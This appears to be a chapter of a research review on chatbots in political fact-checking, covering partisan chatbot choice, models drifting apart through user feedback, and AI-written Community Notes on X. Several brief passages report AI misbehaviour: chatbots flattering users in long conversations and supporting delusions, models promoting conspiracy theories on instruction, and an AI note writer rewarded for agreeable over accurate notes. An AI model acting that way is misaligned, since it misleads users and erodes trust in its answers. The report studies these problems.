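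A well-known chatbot's name can itself serve as a warning, as Grok's seems to have done in Renault and colleagues' experiment. If politicians and the media keep repeating that a chatbot belongs to one party, its name may eventually have the same effect as DiGiuseppe and Robison's message. A single notice in a survey can't show how strong that effect would become over years.

### Choosing a different corrector

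In most of these experiments, people could reject a correction but couldn't switch to a different chatbot. Outside an experiment they can do both. Rejecting corrections and choosing partisan chatbots are separate problems, because someone who accepts whatever a chatbot tells them may still choose only chatbots aligned with their own party.

Participants in He and colleagues' free-choice study often sorted themselves this way. Of the liberals, 88.8% chose the left bot, and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right bot. At these rates, if there were equal numbers of liberals and conservatives and no moderates, the right bot's audience would be 85% conservative and the left bot's would be 71% liberal.

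People didn't choose a bot on politics alone. Three-quarters of moderates chose the left-leaning bot, as did more than a third of conservatives. Some people may have judged the listed outlets by quality or familiarity, and different examples might have produced a different split.

Sorting did only limited harm here. The right-leaning bot was about six or seven points less accurate on true headlines, which by the earlier calculation would lower its users' trust in true news by a little over 0.1 points. But both bots drew on fact-checking organizations. A partisan bot that avoided them could make many more mistakes, and its users would have little reason to suspect it.

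Before using the bots they had chosen, liberals and conservatives didn't differ significantly in their trust in true headlines from Reuters and the Associated Press. After the bots gave correct verdicts, conservatives trusted those headlines slightly less than liberals did. He and colleagues suggest that conservatives' distrust of sites such as Snopes may explain part of this gap.

Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, summarize a companion experiment in which 1,884 Americans evaluated answers from four AI systems and then chose one, with payment for accuracy. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in an initial task and 19.9 points in the later paid one. Payment for accuracy didn't make the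 parties choose alike, though they were far from completely separated.

Overall, 71% of people returned to a model they had previously preferred. Half the participants saw brand names and half saw neutral labels. The researchers' formula implies repeat rates of about 77% with names and 65% without. Brand loyalty may therefore explain some of the repetition, but much of it remained when people could judge only by the answers.

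Törnberg and colleagues asked whether sorting could also change the models. AI companies often train their models further on user feedback. If Democrats and Republicans use different models, this feedback might shift each model towards its own users' views, which would then attract more people who share them.

To test the learning step, the researchers trained pairs of identical open-weight models on simulated feedback based on Pew surveys. In each pair, one copy learned from a 90% Democratic audience and the other from a 90% Republican audience. The researchers then asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties strongly disagree.

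| Model | Questions on which the two copies gave different answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% |

The researchers repeated the training five times for each model, and the average difference was in the expected political direction every time. However, the models were small, and the strength of the training mattered a lot. With gentler training, the Qwen copies differed on only 3.1% of questions and the Mistral copies on 3.8%.

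A simulation with 5,000 users and four models then combined sorting with learning. On a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), each model changed as follows after a round of feedback:

new position = old position + *η* × (audience average − old position) − *λ* × old position

Here *η* is how strongly the model learns from its users, and *λ* is how strongly its developer pulls it back to the centre. If the audience stays the same, the model settles at *η* ÷ (*η* + *λ*) times the audience's average position. That average is 0.32 for a 90% Republican audience, so with the researchers' main values of 0.05 for *η* and 0.01 for *λ*, the model would settle at about 0.27. Raising *λ* to 0.05 would lower that to 0.16.

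In the simulation, small initial differences grew when users cared enough about political fit and the developer's influence was weak enough, but not under other plausible settings. The simulation therefore describes a risk and can't show whether the same thing is happening with commercial chatbots, especially since companies disclose little about how they use feedback.

Developers could interrupt the process by pooling feedback from everyone. In a single test with an even smaller Qwen model, full pooling reduced the share of questions that got different answers from 31.9% to 3.8%. Pooling would be fairly simple within one company but much harder between competitors. The questions came from opinion surveys, so models that came to answer them differently might still agree on whether an event happened.

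Democrats and Republicans might get different answers even if they use the same model. When researchers trained Mistral on feedback that identified each user's party, it gave the two groups different answers to 19% to 24% of new questions. Qwen did so on only 3% to 4%.

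## AI-written Community Notes judged by both sides, 2025–2026

People who choose their own chatbot may pick one that shares their politics. Community Notes works against this sorting because X shows a note under a post only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful. AI systems have been able to write these notes since September 2025, though people still decide which ones appear. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran an AI writer on X for three months and compared its notes with human notes on the same posts. Left-leaning and centrist raters clearly preferred the AI's notes, but right-leaning raters showed hardly any preference for them.

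### How Community Notes scores a note

Volunteers rate each proposed note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X doesn't simply average these ratings. It uses bridging, a scoring rule that favours notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree. The method behind it, matrix factorisation, predicts every rating with the same formula:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + (*f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ)

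- *μ* is the baseline for all ratings.
- *i*ᵤ is the rater's leniency, or how readily that person calls notes helpful.
- *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness, which serves as its score.
- *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

The software finds the values that best fit millions of past ratings. It infers viewpoints from who tends to agree with whom, without using anyone's party affiliation. According to Li and Bakker, the viewpoint scale closely matches political ideology, with the left below zero and the right above it.

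If only raters on a note's own side find it helpful, the viewpoint term explains much of their praise and the note gets little credit. In an invented example, 30 left-leaning raters (viewpoint −1) and 10 right-leaning raters (+1) judge two notes. Baseline and leniency add up to 0.20 for every rater. All the left-leaning raters find Note A helpful, and none of the right-leaning raters do. In each group, 70% find Note B helpful and the rest call it unhelpful.

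| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating from the left | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Average rating from the right | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Average of all 40 ratings | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Note's viewpoint | −0.50 | 0.00 |
| Note's score | 0.30 | 0.50 |

For Note A, the formula gives 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.50 = 1.00 on the left and 0.20 + 0.30 − 0.50 = 0.00 on the right, matching the ratings. A simple average would rank Note A first, but bridging ranks Note B well ahead.

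X's main model currently rates a note helpful only if it has a score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5, and meets some other conditions (Laprevotte, *Needs More Ratings*, 2026). Note B would pass and Note A would fail. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) reports that a note with a score of −0.08 or lower is marked unhelpful, and that anything in between needs more ratings.

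The example leaves out a penalty for notes with few ratings. Laprevotte calculates that each note in effect starts with about nine extra ratings that count as zero helpfulness:

score = *r* × *k* ÷ (*k* + 8.97)

Here *k* is the number of ratings, and *r* is the average amount by which they exceed what baseline, leniency and viewpoint predict. A note with an *r* of 0.50 scores 0.35 after 20 ratings, reaches the threshold after 36, and scores 0.41 after 40.

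The penalty stops a few enthusiasts from getting a note published, but it also holds back good notes that few people see. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that met the main model's other conditions. About a third would have reached the 0.40 threshold if they had kept getting similar ratings, but 44% of the older notes in this group received no ratings after their first day. X added a second model in late 2025 that can publish some notes with fewer ratings, but it still publishes only about 9% of all notes.

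### How an AI writes a note

X announced its AI writer programme in July 2025 and admitted the first writer on September 2. Anyone can build an AI writer. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the rules in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They work on Community Notes, so this is X's own account of its programme.

A new AI writer must first pass three automatic checks on 50 trial notes. At least 95% of the notes must have working links, and at least 98% must be free of apparent harassment or abuse. For the third check, a small language model called ClaimOpinion predicts whether raters would find that a note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. Of the 65 accounts that started this process, 32 later submitted notes for rating.

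After that, the writer's daily allowance depends on its "hit rate", the share of its notes that raters find helpful minus the share they find unhelpful. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Human writers average about 1.4% on a similar measure, so an AI writer has to do much better than the average human writer to post many notes a day. Each note can have up to 280 characters and must link to a source, according to X's developer documentation. Raters can see which notes an AI wrote.

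Li and Bakker's writer used two LLMs and worked as follows:

1. X supplied a post that users had flagged as possibly misleading. The program added the date, any images and any post it was replying to or quoting.
2. Grok 4 Fast searched the web and X for evidence, with instructions to find sources from across the political spectrum.
3. GPT-5-mini decided whether the post needed a note. It passed over 29% of posts because people were unlikely to find them misleading and 7% because the evidence was too thin.
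4. GPT-5-mini wrote the note.
5. The program checked the note's links and length and ran it through ClaimOpinion.

The largest AI writer is X's own "Community Writer", which drafts notes with Grok 4.20 and a version of Grok trained further on Community Notes data. Other models then reject drafts that raters seem unlikely to approve. Once a note is up for rating, the system checks its ratings every minute and deletes the note if it looks likely to fail.

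In February 2026 X also launched Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note when a user requests one, according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*. Contributors then rate the draft and suggest changes, and the AI revises it. This repeats until the note settles as helpful or two weeks pass, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026).

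### What 42,521 raters thought

Between November 1, 2025 and January 31, 2026, Li and Bakker's AI writer produced 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts, but about half of the posts had no human note. Together, the notes received 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

The researchers used X's viewpoint scale to sort raters into three groups. They then estimated each group's average rating, adjusting for differences in how generous raters were and how well liked notes were. The figures below combine their model's estimates, on the scale from 0 to 1.

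| Raters | Human notes | AI notes | AI advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.754 | 0.849 | +0.095 |
| Neutral | 0.785 | 0.883 | +0.098 |
| Right-leaning | 0.726 | 0.738 | +0.012 |

The advantage was about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters, equivalent to one rater in ten switching from "not helpful" to "helpful". Among right-leaning raters it was about 0.01, probably too small to distinguish from zero.

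Li and Bakker write that AI notes got better ratings than human notes "across the political spectrum". Their unadjusted figures support this. On average, 73% of right-leaning raters' ratings of an AI note were "helpful", compared with 67% for a human note. But these percentages don't account for some raters being more generous than others, and even in these percentages, the gap between AI and human notes was only half as large among right-leaning raters as among left-leaning ones.

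In the same estimates, the two sides disagreed more about AI notes than about human notes. Left-leaning raters scored human notes 0.03 higher than right-leaning raters did, and AI notes 0.11 higher. Neither side rated AI notes lower than human notes on average.

Another version of the model treats viewpoint as a continuous scale:

AI advantage = 0.104 − 0.087*f*ᵤ − 0.190*f*ᵤ²

By this formula, the advantage falls to zero at a viewpoint of about 0.55, and people further to the right preferred human notes. On the left, the advantage doesn't reach zero until about −1.0. The curve is least reliable at its ends, where there are fewer raters, but it suggests that the average for the right obscures a group that liked the AI's notes less.

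The choice of sources might explain part of the difference. The AI cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes and the BBC in 4.2%, while people cited them in 1.6% and 1.1%. Human writers relied more on posts on X, which they cited in 18.7% of their notes. The AI also cited Snopes more often, and He and colleagues suggested that conservatives may distrust such sites. But no single outlet appeared in more than 8% of the AI's notes, and Li and Bakker didn't test whether right-leaning raters objected to particular sources. Raters also saw both the text and the AI label, so the study can't separate their effects.

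The AI did best on health claims and conspiracy theories, which have plenty of authoritative sources. It had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, perhaps because it had no tools for detecting fake images.

Raters can attach tags to explain their judgments. They were more likely to credit AI notes than human notes with good sources (58% vs. 51%). Among raters who weren't fully satisfied, fewer called the AI notes argumentative or biased (15% vs. 22%), but more said the note wasn't needed (37% vs. 26%). The AI sometimes took a joke or a personal opinion literally and corrected it.

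### Why X published fewer of the AI's notes

X published a smaller share of the AI notes (13.07%) than of the human notes (18.02%), even though the AI notes were rated better. Raters also rejected a smaller share of the AI notes as unhelpful (1.1%, compared with 4.1% of the human notes), so most of the unpublished AI notes were left undecided.

Timing is the most likely reason. A person can write a note as soon as a post appears, but an AI writer has to wait until enough users have flagged it. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Earlier notes stay visible longer and collect more ratings. The median was 51 ratings for human notes and 22 for AI notes. If the penalty worked then as Laprevotte describes it now, a note with 51 ratings needed an *r* of 0.47 to reach the threshold, and a note with 22 needed 0.56.

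To make a fairer comparison, Li and Bakker kept only the ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, then ran X's scoring software again. This left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes. The AI notes now had a higher average score (0.21, compared with 0.18), and the difference was statistically significant. They also passed the threshold slightly more often (2.4%, compared with 1.9%), but that gap could easily be due to chance. Both rates were low because discarding most of the ratings made the penalty much harsher.

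The common-rater check controls for who rated the notes but not for the order in which raters read them. Someone who has just read one note may find the next one redundant or easier to believe.

Other comparisons also suggest that the AI's disadvantage came mostly from timing. When an AI note and a human note on the same post appeared within an hour of each other, X published 21.6% of the AI notes and 22.8% of the human ones. That comparison included only 190 AI notes, so it could have missed a difference of several points.

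These results don't show that X would publish AI notes more often than human ones if both had an equal start. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, they rated the two equally 71% of the time, the AI note higher 15.8% of the time, and the human note higher 13.2% of the time. The weak response on the right may also have held the AI notes back, because bridging attributes extra praise from one side partly to viewpoint.

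X's own Community Writer has done better than Li and Bakker's writer. Miller and colleagues report that it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of published notes in June 2026. The two writers can't be compared directly, because the Community Writer came later, used different models and could filter out posts that were unlikely to get enough ratings.

### From 11% to more than half

The share of published notes written by AI grew from a small minority to a majority in about five months. The first three figures below come from Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, including its later article on eight AI contributors. The last comes from Miller and colleagues.

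| Period | Writers counted | Share of published notes |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | All AI writers | 11% |
| Early January 2026 | All AI writers | About 18% |
| Early to mid-May 2026 | Eight AI writers | 50.3% |
| June 2026 | X's Community Writer alone | 52% |

X started Community Notes on the principle that users, not the platform, would decide which notes appear. Users still rate the notes, but a system that X built and runs now writes most of the ones they approve.

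Miller and colleagues describe AI writing as "additive on top of human note writers". X published 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than just before the first AI writer started. Of the posts with a published note in June, 42% had only AI notes and 30% had only human ones. Miller and colleagues take the 42% as a sign that people saw no need to write an alternative.

But people have no reason to write a note where an adequate AI note already exists, so the 42% must include some posts that people would otherwise have covered. X's own figures suggest that the number of published notes written by people has fallen. Suppose X published 100 notes a day before the AI writers arrived, all by people. An 86% rise would bring that to 186. If the Community Writer still had its June share in September, it wrote about 97 of those, leaving 89 for people and all other AI writers combined. On those assumptions,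 people wrote at least 11% fewer published notes than a year earlier.

### Fewer people writing and rating

Human participation in Community Notes was already falling before AI writers arrived. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou on participation after X built Grok into its conversations in March 2025. Zhou and Hou used data from the three months before the launch to project participation without Grok. In the three months after the launch, the numbers of note requests, active contributors, notes written and ratings all fell significantly below the projection.

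The projection is the weak point because it is based on only three months, and any other change on X that spring would look like an effect of Grok. Renault, Mosleh and Rand also found a substantial drop in proposed notes. They suspect that people use chatbots instead of Community Notes, but say their data can't establish the cause.

Evidence from individual posts doesn't clearly show whether Grok replaces Community Notes. Wack and Warren found that 84.4% of the 29,294 posts that users asked Grok to check in early 2026 never received a note, published or not. This could mean that Grok mostly covers posts that note writers would have ignored, or that some people would have written a note if they hadn't already got an answer. Grok is faster, since the median published note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok.

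AI writers could also discourage people by covering the easy cases first, which would leave newcomers fewer chances to get a first note published. Laprevotte cites research finding that people whose first note was published were far more likely to write again. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) had already found weaknesses in how the programme recruits and keeps authors, and warned that AI writers and Grok might affect participation.

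X could replace lost writers with more AI, but replacing the raters would defeat the purpose of having people from both sides judge the notes. Losing raters also matters because the scoring penalizes notes with few ratings. In the earlier example, a note with 40 ratings scored 0.41, enough to be published. With 20 ratings, the same note would score 0.35 and stay hidden, even if people's opinion of it were the same. Losing raters mainly from one side would be worse, because the remaining ratings would provide less evidence of agreement between the sides.

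AI writers seem to use raters' time well. X's writer received 22% of all ratings in June while producing more than half of the published notes. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study of the programme's first seven months by the think tank R Street, calculated that X collected 304 ratings for every AI note it published and 908 for every human one. Part of this difference comes from deleting weak notes early. Needing fewer ratings per published note could help to keep volunteers, since people probably like seeing their ratings lead to a published note. It is unknown whether they will keep rating for years when a machine has written most of the notes.

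### Accuracy and discernment

Li and Bakker measured whether people found notes helpful but didn't check whether the notes were true. The nearest evidence on accuracy comes from raters who weren't fully satisfied, of whom 24.0% tagged AI notes as incorrect and 22.6% tagged human notes that way, a difference that could be chance. The AI notes' better ratings therefore seem to come more from their tone and sources than from fewer perceived mistakes.

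Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97% of human-written notes on COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. That study predates AI writers and covers a topic on which good sources are easy to find, so it doesn't show whether AI notes about a protest or a war are accurate.

Bridging selects notes that both sides accept, so it will reject some accurate ones. Note A in the earlier example could be completely true and still fail. A false note could also pass if it sounded fair and no rater noticed the error. X has trained its AI writer on what people found helpful, which rewards agreeable notes as well as accurate ones. As AI writers get better at winning raters' approval, that approval may become a poorer guide to accuracy.

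Even a note that raters don't approve can mislead people. In October 2025, a proposed note wrongly stated that MSNBC's video of a large protest in Boston dated from 2017, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). X never published the note, so the rating system worked as intended. But contributors can see notes still awaiting a decision, and screenshots of this one spread. Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post that he later deleted.

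Community Notes may also be getting less independent of Grok. In June 2025 Grok was already citing a Community Note as evidence. Grok models now write most published notes, and 2.6% of the human notes in Li and Bakker's study cited Grok's replies. Someone who asks Grok about a post and then sees a note that agrees may think two separate sources have confirmed the answer when both came from Grok.

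Researchers also lack evidence on how AI notes affect readers. Earlier studies found that notes reduce the spread of misleading posts, and one cited by Miller and colleagues found a 46% drop in reposts. Those studies measured sharing and examined posts that already had a note. To measure discernment, researchers would need to randomly assign AI notes, human notes or no notes.

Community Notes doesn't publish notes confirming that a post is accurate, so any gain in discernment from notes would have to come almost entirely from readers' judgments of false posts. Contributors wrote 2,981 such confirmations on the posts that Wack and Warren studied, more than a quarter of all the notes on those posts, but readers saw none of them because X's scoring software excludes them from display. Li and Bakker's AI writer also wrote no note when it classified a post as not misleading. False posts without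 a note may therefore benefit from the implied truth effect.

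## Whether AI can help political opponents agree on facts

Community Notes needs people from both sides to approve each correction. Some writers think chatbots could help opponents agree more directly, because millions of people now ask the same few models questions and tend to get similar answers. AI might then help restore the common sources and methods that political opponents can use to settle what is true.

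### The hopeful argument

In a March 2026 essay, *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, the philosopher Dan Williams argued that AI can help political opponents agree on facts. He thinks social media took influence away from experts and editors, and that LLMs "shift influence back towards expert opinion" (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*). A chatbot can answer one person's particular doubts without tiring, and it is polite, whereas human experts often come across as condescending.

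Williams expects AI answers to stay fairly accurate because AI companies sell to a huge and politically varied public and would lose customers if their models were unreliable. Even Grok, the product of Musk's attempts to build an "anti-woke" AI, often gives answers that match those of fact-checkers. Williams also finds Grokipedia, Musk's alternative to Wikipedia, "generally pretty reliable", according to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya.

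The economics blogger Noah Smith, in an essay that Asia Times republished, hopes for a "Digital Walter Cronkite", after the CBS newsreader of the 1960s and 1970s. He argues that a Democrat who mostly talks politics with other Democrats hears the average view of her circle, while a chatbot trained on text by people in both parties should give her something closer to the average view of the country.

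But expert opinion and the national average can differ widely. Most people in DiGiuseppe and Robison's initial sample held some economic belief that economists reject, and a chatbot that reflected the public might well repeat it. Williams's version fits the evidence better. On factual questions, the models tend towards the fact-checkers' view. On questions of value, even many Democrats see the models' answers as left-leaning, which we wouldn't expect if the answers reflected the national average. People who write a lot count for more in the training text, and developers keep adjusting a model after it has learned from that text.

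Both versions require that opponents who ask a chatbot get the same answer, that enough of them ask, and that they accept the answer when they dislike it.

### Same question, same answer?

In *Pro-social media*, Matthews calls LLMs a "converging" technology because they behave much the same way for everyone until a user adds context. His example is the dispute on X after an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis. People argued over whether she had tried to run the agent down. Some asked Grok, which concluded from images and eyewitness accounts that she hadn't, and this annoyed many conservatives. Matthews reports that Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 gave similar answers.

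He is less sure about long conversations, in which a chatbot may start telling users what they want to hear and, in extreme cases, support their delusions. Chatbots on X have also been less consistent than in his example. Grok and Perplexity sometimes gave opposite verdicts on the same post, and Grok sometimes contradicted itself.

Williams doubts that anyone can build a highly capable model that also spreads conspiracy theories. That may be true of a model that misleads people about everything, but an owner with an agenda would need to change only a few answers. Three of the four newer models that Costello and colleagues tested usually promoted a conspiracy theory when instructed to. The changes that led Grok to praise Hitler failed because people noticed, but a slight bias on one topic would be much harder to spot.

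The risk of losing customers also does little to deter errors that customers can't see. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, a consistently wrong LLM persuaded people who never learned the right answers at least as often as an accurate one did. *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* (Kotran, 2026) makes a better version of the commercial argument, that the companies build mainly for lawyers, bankers and other professionals who need accurate work. Those customers would catch a bad contract summary, but probably not a slanted answer about an election.

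### Who asks, and who listens

Kotran cites Pew surveys from 2026 in which half of American adults had used a chatbot, a quarter used one daily, and 42% used them to search for information. AP-NORC's poll about the midterms found that far fewer turn to them first in politics. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* lists some questions that X users asked in a single day, including how much heating and cooling firms mark up refrigerant and whether Keir Starmer and Bill Gates planned to eliminate livestock.

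*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, a preprint from May 2026, expects AI mostly to reinforce existing habits. It predicts that most people will go on consuming little political news and that durable changes in public opinion will remain difficult. Williams partly agrees, claiming an effect only "at the margin", and thinks that bringing immigration policy closer to voters' preferences would do more to reduce right-wing populism than any change in the information environment, according to Hvylya's *Anti-social media*.

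The third premise has the best experimental support. In He and colleagues' studies, correct verdicts from bots on the other political side influenced people nearly as much as verdicts from bots on their own side. Debunking conversations have also worked on people in both parties. The main evidence against the premise is that a warning about bias cut GPT-4.1's persuasiveness by more than a quarter, and that naming Grok was enough to split responses by party.

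These experiments measured people one at a time, in private. Someone who loses an argument on X when an opponent tags Grok has an audience, and may care more about saving face than about the answer. A more realistic test would pair people who disagree about a checkable claim, let them question a chatbot together, and then ask each privately what they believe.

All three premises are empirical, and nobody has tested them together at scale. The *Financial Times* published an analysis in March 2026 headlined "Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite", according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026). The analysis drew on a large American election survey, but Kotran describes it as a simulation, so it can't show that chatbot users have moved closer together. Williams calls his thesis "highly speculative" and says it rests mainly on his own extensive use of LLMs,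 according to Hvylya's *Philosopher explained how LLMs could undo the damage*. A stronger test would give a random half of a large group access to a chatbot for several months, then check whether the Democrats and Republicans in that half had converged on the facts.

### Owners and rival models

Hvylya's *LLMs as new intelligence bureaus* reports that Williams likens chatbots to the "intelligence bureaus" Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago, in which experts would assemble the facts for citizens and policymakers. Lippmann had institutions in mind, whereas profit-seeking companies run the chatbots. Roper complains that society has merely swapped media owners for "AI technocrats". The ACLU describes a worst case in which a handful of organizations control the LLMs that everyone uses and can filter what people learn. The more chatbots succeed in helping political opponents agree on facts,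 the stronger this objection becomes, because a source that both parties trust would be the most valuable one to control.

Advertising could do damage even without political intent. Researchers who study polarization point out in the Miami Herald that Facebook and other platforms polarized people as a by-product of trying to keep them on their apps longer. They see AI companies starting to do the same. Subscriptions give companies a better reason to be trustworthy, but Schneier and Sanders doubt, in *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, that anyone yet knows whether subscriptions can sustain the business.

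Paying customers can easily switch to another chatbot, which one reader of Smith's blog, Noahpinion, finds somewhat reassuring. But they can also switch because an accurate answer annoyed them. Marginal Revolution's *Might AI possibly boost social trust?* (2023) predicted that people would soon have a variety of LLMs with which "to generate the kinds of answers they want".

*A League of LLMs*, a blog post by Cornelissen, reports that his research firm has seen conservatives consult Grok and progressives consult Anthropic's models, though many people use ChatGPT. The firm has not published figures, but its observation fits the sorting that Törnberg and colleagues measured. Using different chatbots would do little harm to agreement on facts as long as the chatbots gave the same factual answers. Agreement would suffer if a popular partisan model began to leave out professional fact-checkers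 and other sources that the other models rely on.

### When everyone agrees on the wrong answer

Smith adds in a footnote that people can come to share a belief without its being true. A little algebra makes his point clearer. Suppose two people disagree about whether a claim is true, so exactly one of them is right. Each consults the same chatbot with probability *c* and adopts its verdict with probability *a*, and the chatbot is right with probability *p*. Then:

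chance that the mistaken person switches = *c* × *p* × *a*

chance that the correct person switches = *c* × (1 − *p*) × *a*

chance that they end up agreeing = *c* × *a*

The chatbot's accuracy drops out of the last line. If each consults it a quarter of the time and accepts half of what it answers, the two will come to agree in 12.5% of cases whether the chatbot is brilliant or guessing. Accuracy determines only what they agree on. At 80% accuracy, they settle on the truth in 10% of cases and on the falsehood in 2.5%. (Real people reject wrong verdicts somewhat more often than right ones, which improves the ratio a little.)

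A careful user might consult a second model. How much that helps depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. In this invented example, each model is right about 80% of claims:

| Claims that both models get wrong | Claims on which they agree | Accuracy when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (independent errors) | 68% | 94% |
| 12% (some shared errors) | 84% | 86% |
| 20% (identical errors) | 100% | 80% |

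In the bottom row, the second opinion adds nothing, although the models look most convincing there because they never disagree. Real models must share some errors, since they learn from much of the same text. *AI as Social Technology* describes an LLM as a link between its users and the people who wrote its training text, although users feel they are dealing only with a machine. Two chatbots may therefore be repeating what the same people wrote. A falsehood that someone plants widely online could also end up in several models' answers. The podcast episode *AI and the Future of Finding Information* (2026) discusses Russian disinformation that has appeared in AI answers about Ukraine.

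Smith cites a study that found "strikingly similar outputs" from different models, but the study covered open-ended writing, so it is weak evidence about factual errors. Grok and Perplexity disagree often enough to rule out the bottom row. We would need to know which posts were false to place the two models in one of the other rows.

The models can also repeat experts' errors. Williams accepts that expert opinion is sometimes wrong and that a narrower range of views could be dangerous. Matthews gives the example of network television news, which in the mid-1960s reached about 90% of the American sets in use at dinnertime. It gave people a shared picture of events but relied heavily on official sources. In 1961 CBS fired the journalist Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation in the South.

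"Expert opinion" can also mean either the view of one confident individual or a body of evidence. In *Power to the laypeople!*, Page (2026) expects AI to weaken experts' authority, which seems to contradict Williams's prediction. His example is Didier Raoult, the French scientist who declared with complete confidence in 2020 that hydroxychloroquine was a remedy for COVID-19, and who treated his credentials as an answer to critics. A chatbot could help a layperson compare such a claim with the published research, so Page and Williams could both be right. A chatbot would have been less useful in March 2020, when there was hardly any research on the question.

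People may also stop checking for themselves. The reliance studies give grounds for this concern, because people did not become better at judging claims without the AI. The same podcast episode contrasts the 40,000 results that a search engine returns for Thomas Jefferson with a chatbot's single authoritative answer. That comparison is weaker grounds for concern, because few people read 40,000 results, and the chatbots in NPR's test challenged propaganda more often than the first page of search results did.

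### Changes to the answers

Showing the evidence before the verdict, or without one, is perhaps the most attractive change. It lets a sceptic reach the conclusion without taking a machine's word for it, and earlier studies cited by He and colleagues found that fact checks worked better with more detail. The experiments suggest that accuracy suffers little, since people who explored Althea's evidence step by step did about as well as those who got a finished verdict. But opponents who see only evidence can each pick out the parts they like, and someone who wants to settle an argument quickly may not read it at all. No study has yet compared how Democrats and Republicans respond to the two formats.

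*AI's Political Architecture* recommends that models express uncertainty when the evidence is mixed and state a conclusion plainly when the evidence is overwhelming. Admitting doubt is honest and may protect a chatbot's reputation when a story changes. However, readers respond badly to a bare "unsure". GPT-3.5's "unsure" verdicts raised belief in two false headlines, and "unverifiable" verdicts from the GPT-5.1 bots lowered trust in true headlines that people had to check with them. It might work better to say what is known and what isn't, as in "the video is genuine, but its date is unconfirmed".

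Citing sources from both sides could answer the complaint that chatbots rely on liberal outlets, but someone has to decide which outlets belong to which side. A study by He and colleagues used a chart from the media-rating company AllSides for this, and its right-leaning bot was somewhat less accurate on true headlines. Requiring balance has also drawn criticism in the past. From 1949 to 1987, the Fairness Doctrine required American broadcasters to present contrasting views on controversial subjects. According to *AI's Political Architecture*, critics thought it made stations avoid such subjects altogether.

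A chatbot could instead look for a source that confirms the claim despite having an interest in denying it. If a story embarrasses Republicans and a conservative outlet confirms it, a Republican has little reason to suspect bias. Lee's small experiment with partisan checkers gives this idea some support. Such sources won't exist for every claim, and partisan outlets often ignore stories that hurt their own side.

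Showing several models' answers side by side would reveal disagreements that readers would miss if they saw only one. It would also let people pick the verdict they prefer, and agreement among the models can look like stronger evidence than it is. The comparison would be more useful if each answer listed its sources, so readers could see when several models had relied on the same article.

### Rules for the companies

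Companies could publish their models' instructions and a log of every change. Outsiders could then trace a sudden shift in Grok's answers to the line that caused it, and an owner could no longer change the instructions quietly. But a company could slant a model's answers through training instead. Disclosure also gives critics material. DiGiuseppe and Robison's most damaging message about ChatGPT used only true details about Sam Altman.

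*AI's Political Architecture* proposes fuller "model cards", the documents that companies publish about their models. In them, companies would explain when a model stays neutral, when it asserts a factual conclusion and who has audited it. Outside auditors would check that the company had explained these choices clearly, but would not dictate how it should resolve disputed questions. That would avoid giving auditors control over what counts as true, but a company with a bad policy could pass by documenting it clearly.

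In *What happens when we start asking AI instead of each other?*, Findlay (2026) wants audits of what each model "knows", but audits of accuracy would come closer to what users need. A Republican who distrusts fact-checkers has no reason to trust an audit that scores chatbots by fact-checkers' verdicts. Instead, people from both parties could choose the claims together and agree on what would count as a correct answer before seeing any model's output. Such an audit would be slow and probably leave out the most contested claims, but neither side could easily dismiss the result.

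Companies could also use cross-party rating, as Community Notes does. Most chatbot answers are private, so companies would have to submit a sample for rating. As with notes, raters can approve a false answer that sounds fair or reject a true one they dislike. Rating is better suited to checking tone and perceived slant, while audits are better suited to checking accuracy.

### Rewriting the news for the other side

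Another approach is to have an LLM rewrite partisan news so that the other side will consider it. *Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026) tested this in two preregistered experiments on opinion headlines and subheadings from MSNBC, a liberal news channel.

For the first experiment, Feroz and Kunst recruited 179 Republicans and picked the ten headlines, out of 20, that conservatives in a pilot test had trusted least. Participants saw either the original version of each headline or one in which an LLM had replaced emotive and moralized words with milder ones, chosen at random. They rated how trustworthy the headline was, whether it told the whole story and how willing they were to consider its perspective. The rewriting had no effect on any of the three ratings.

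In the second experiment, the LLM changed the headlines' framing as well as their wording. Conservatives' ratings rose on all three measures, and liberals, who also took part this time, didn't react against the new versions. Conservatives therefore distrust MSNBC's headlines at least partly because of the headlines' content, and milder vocabulary isn't enough to change that.

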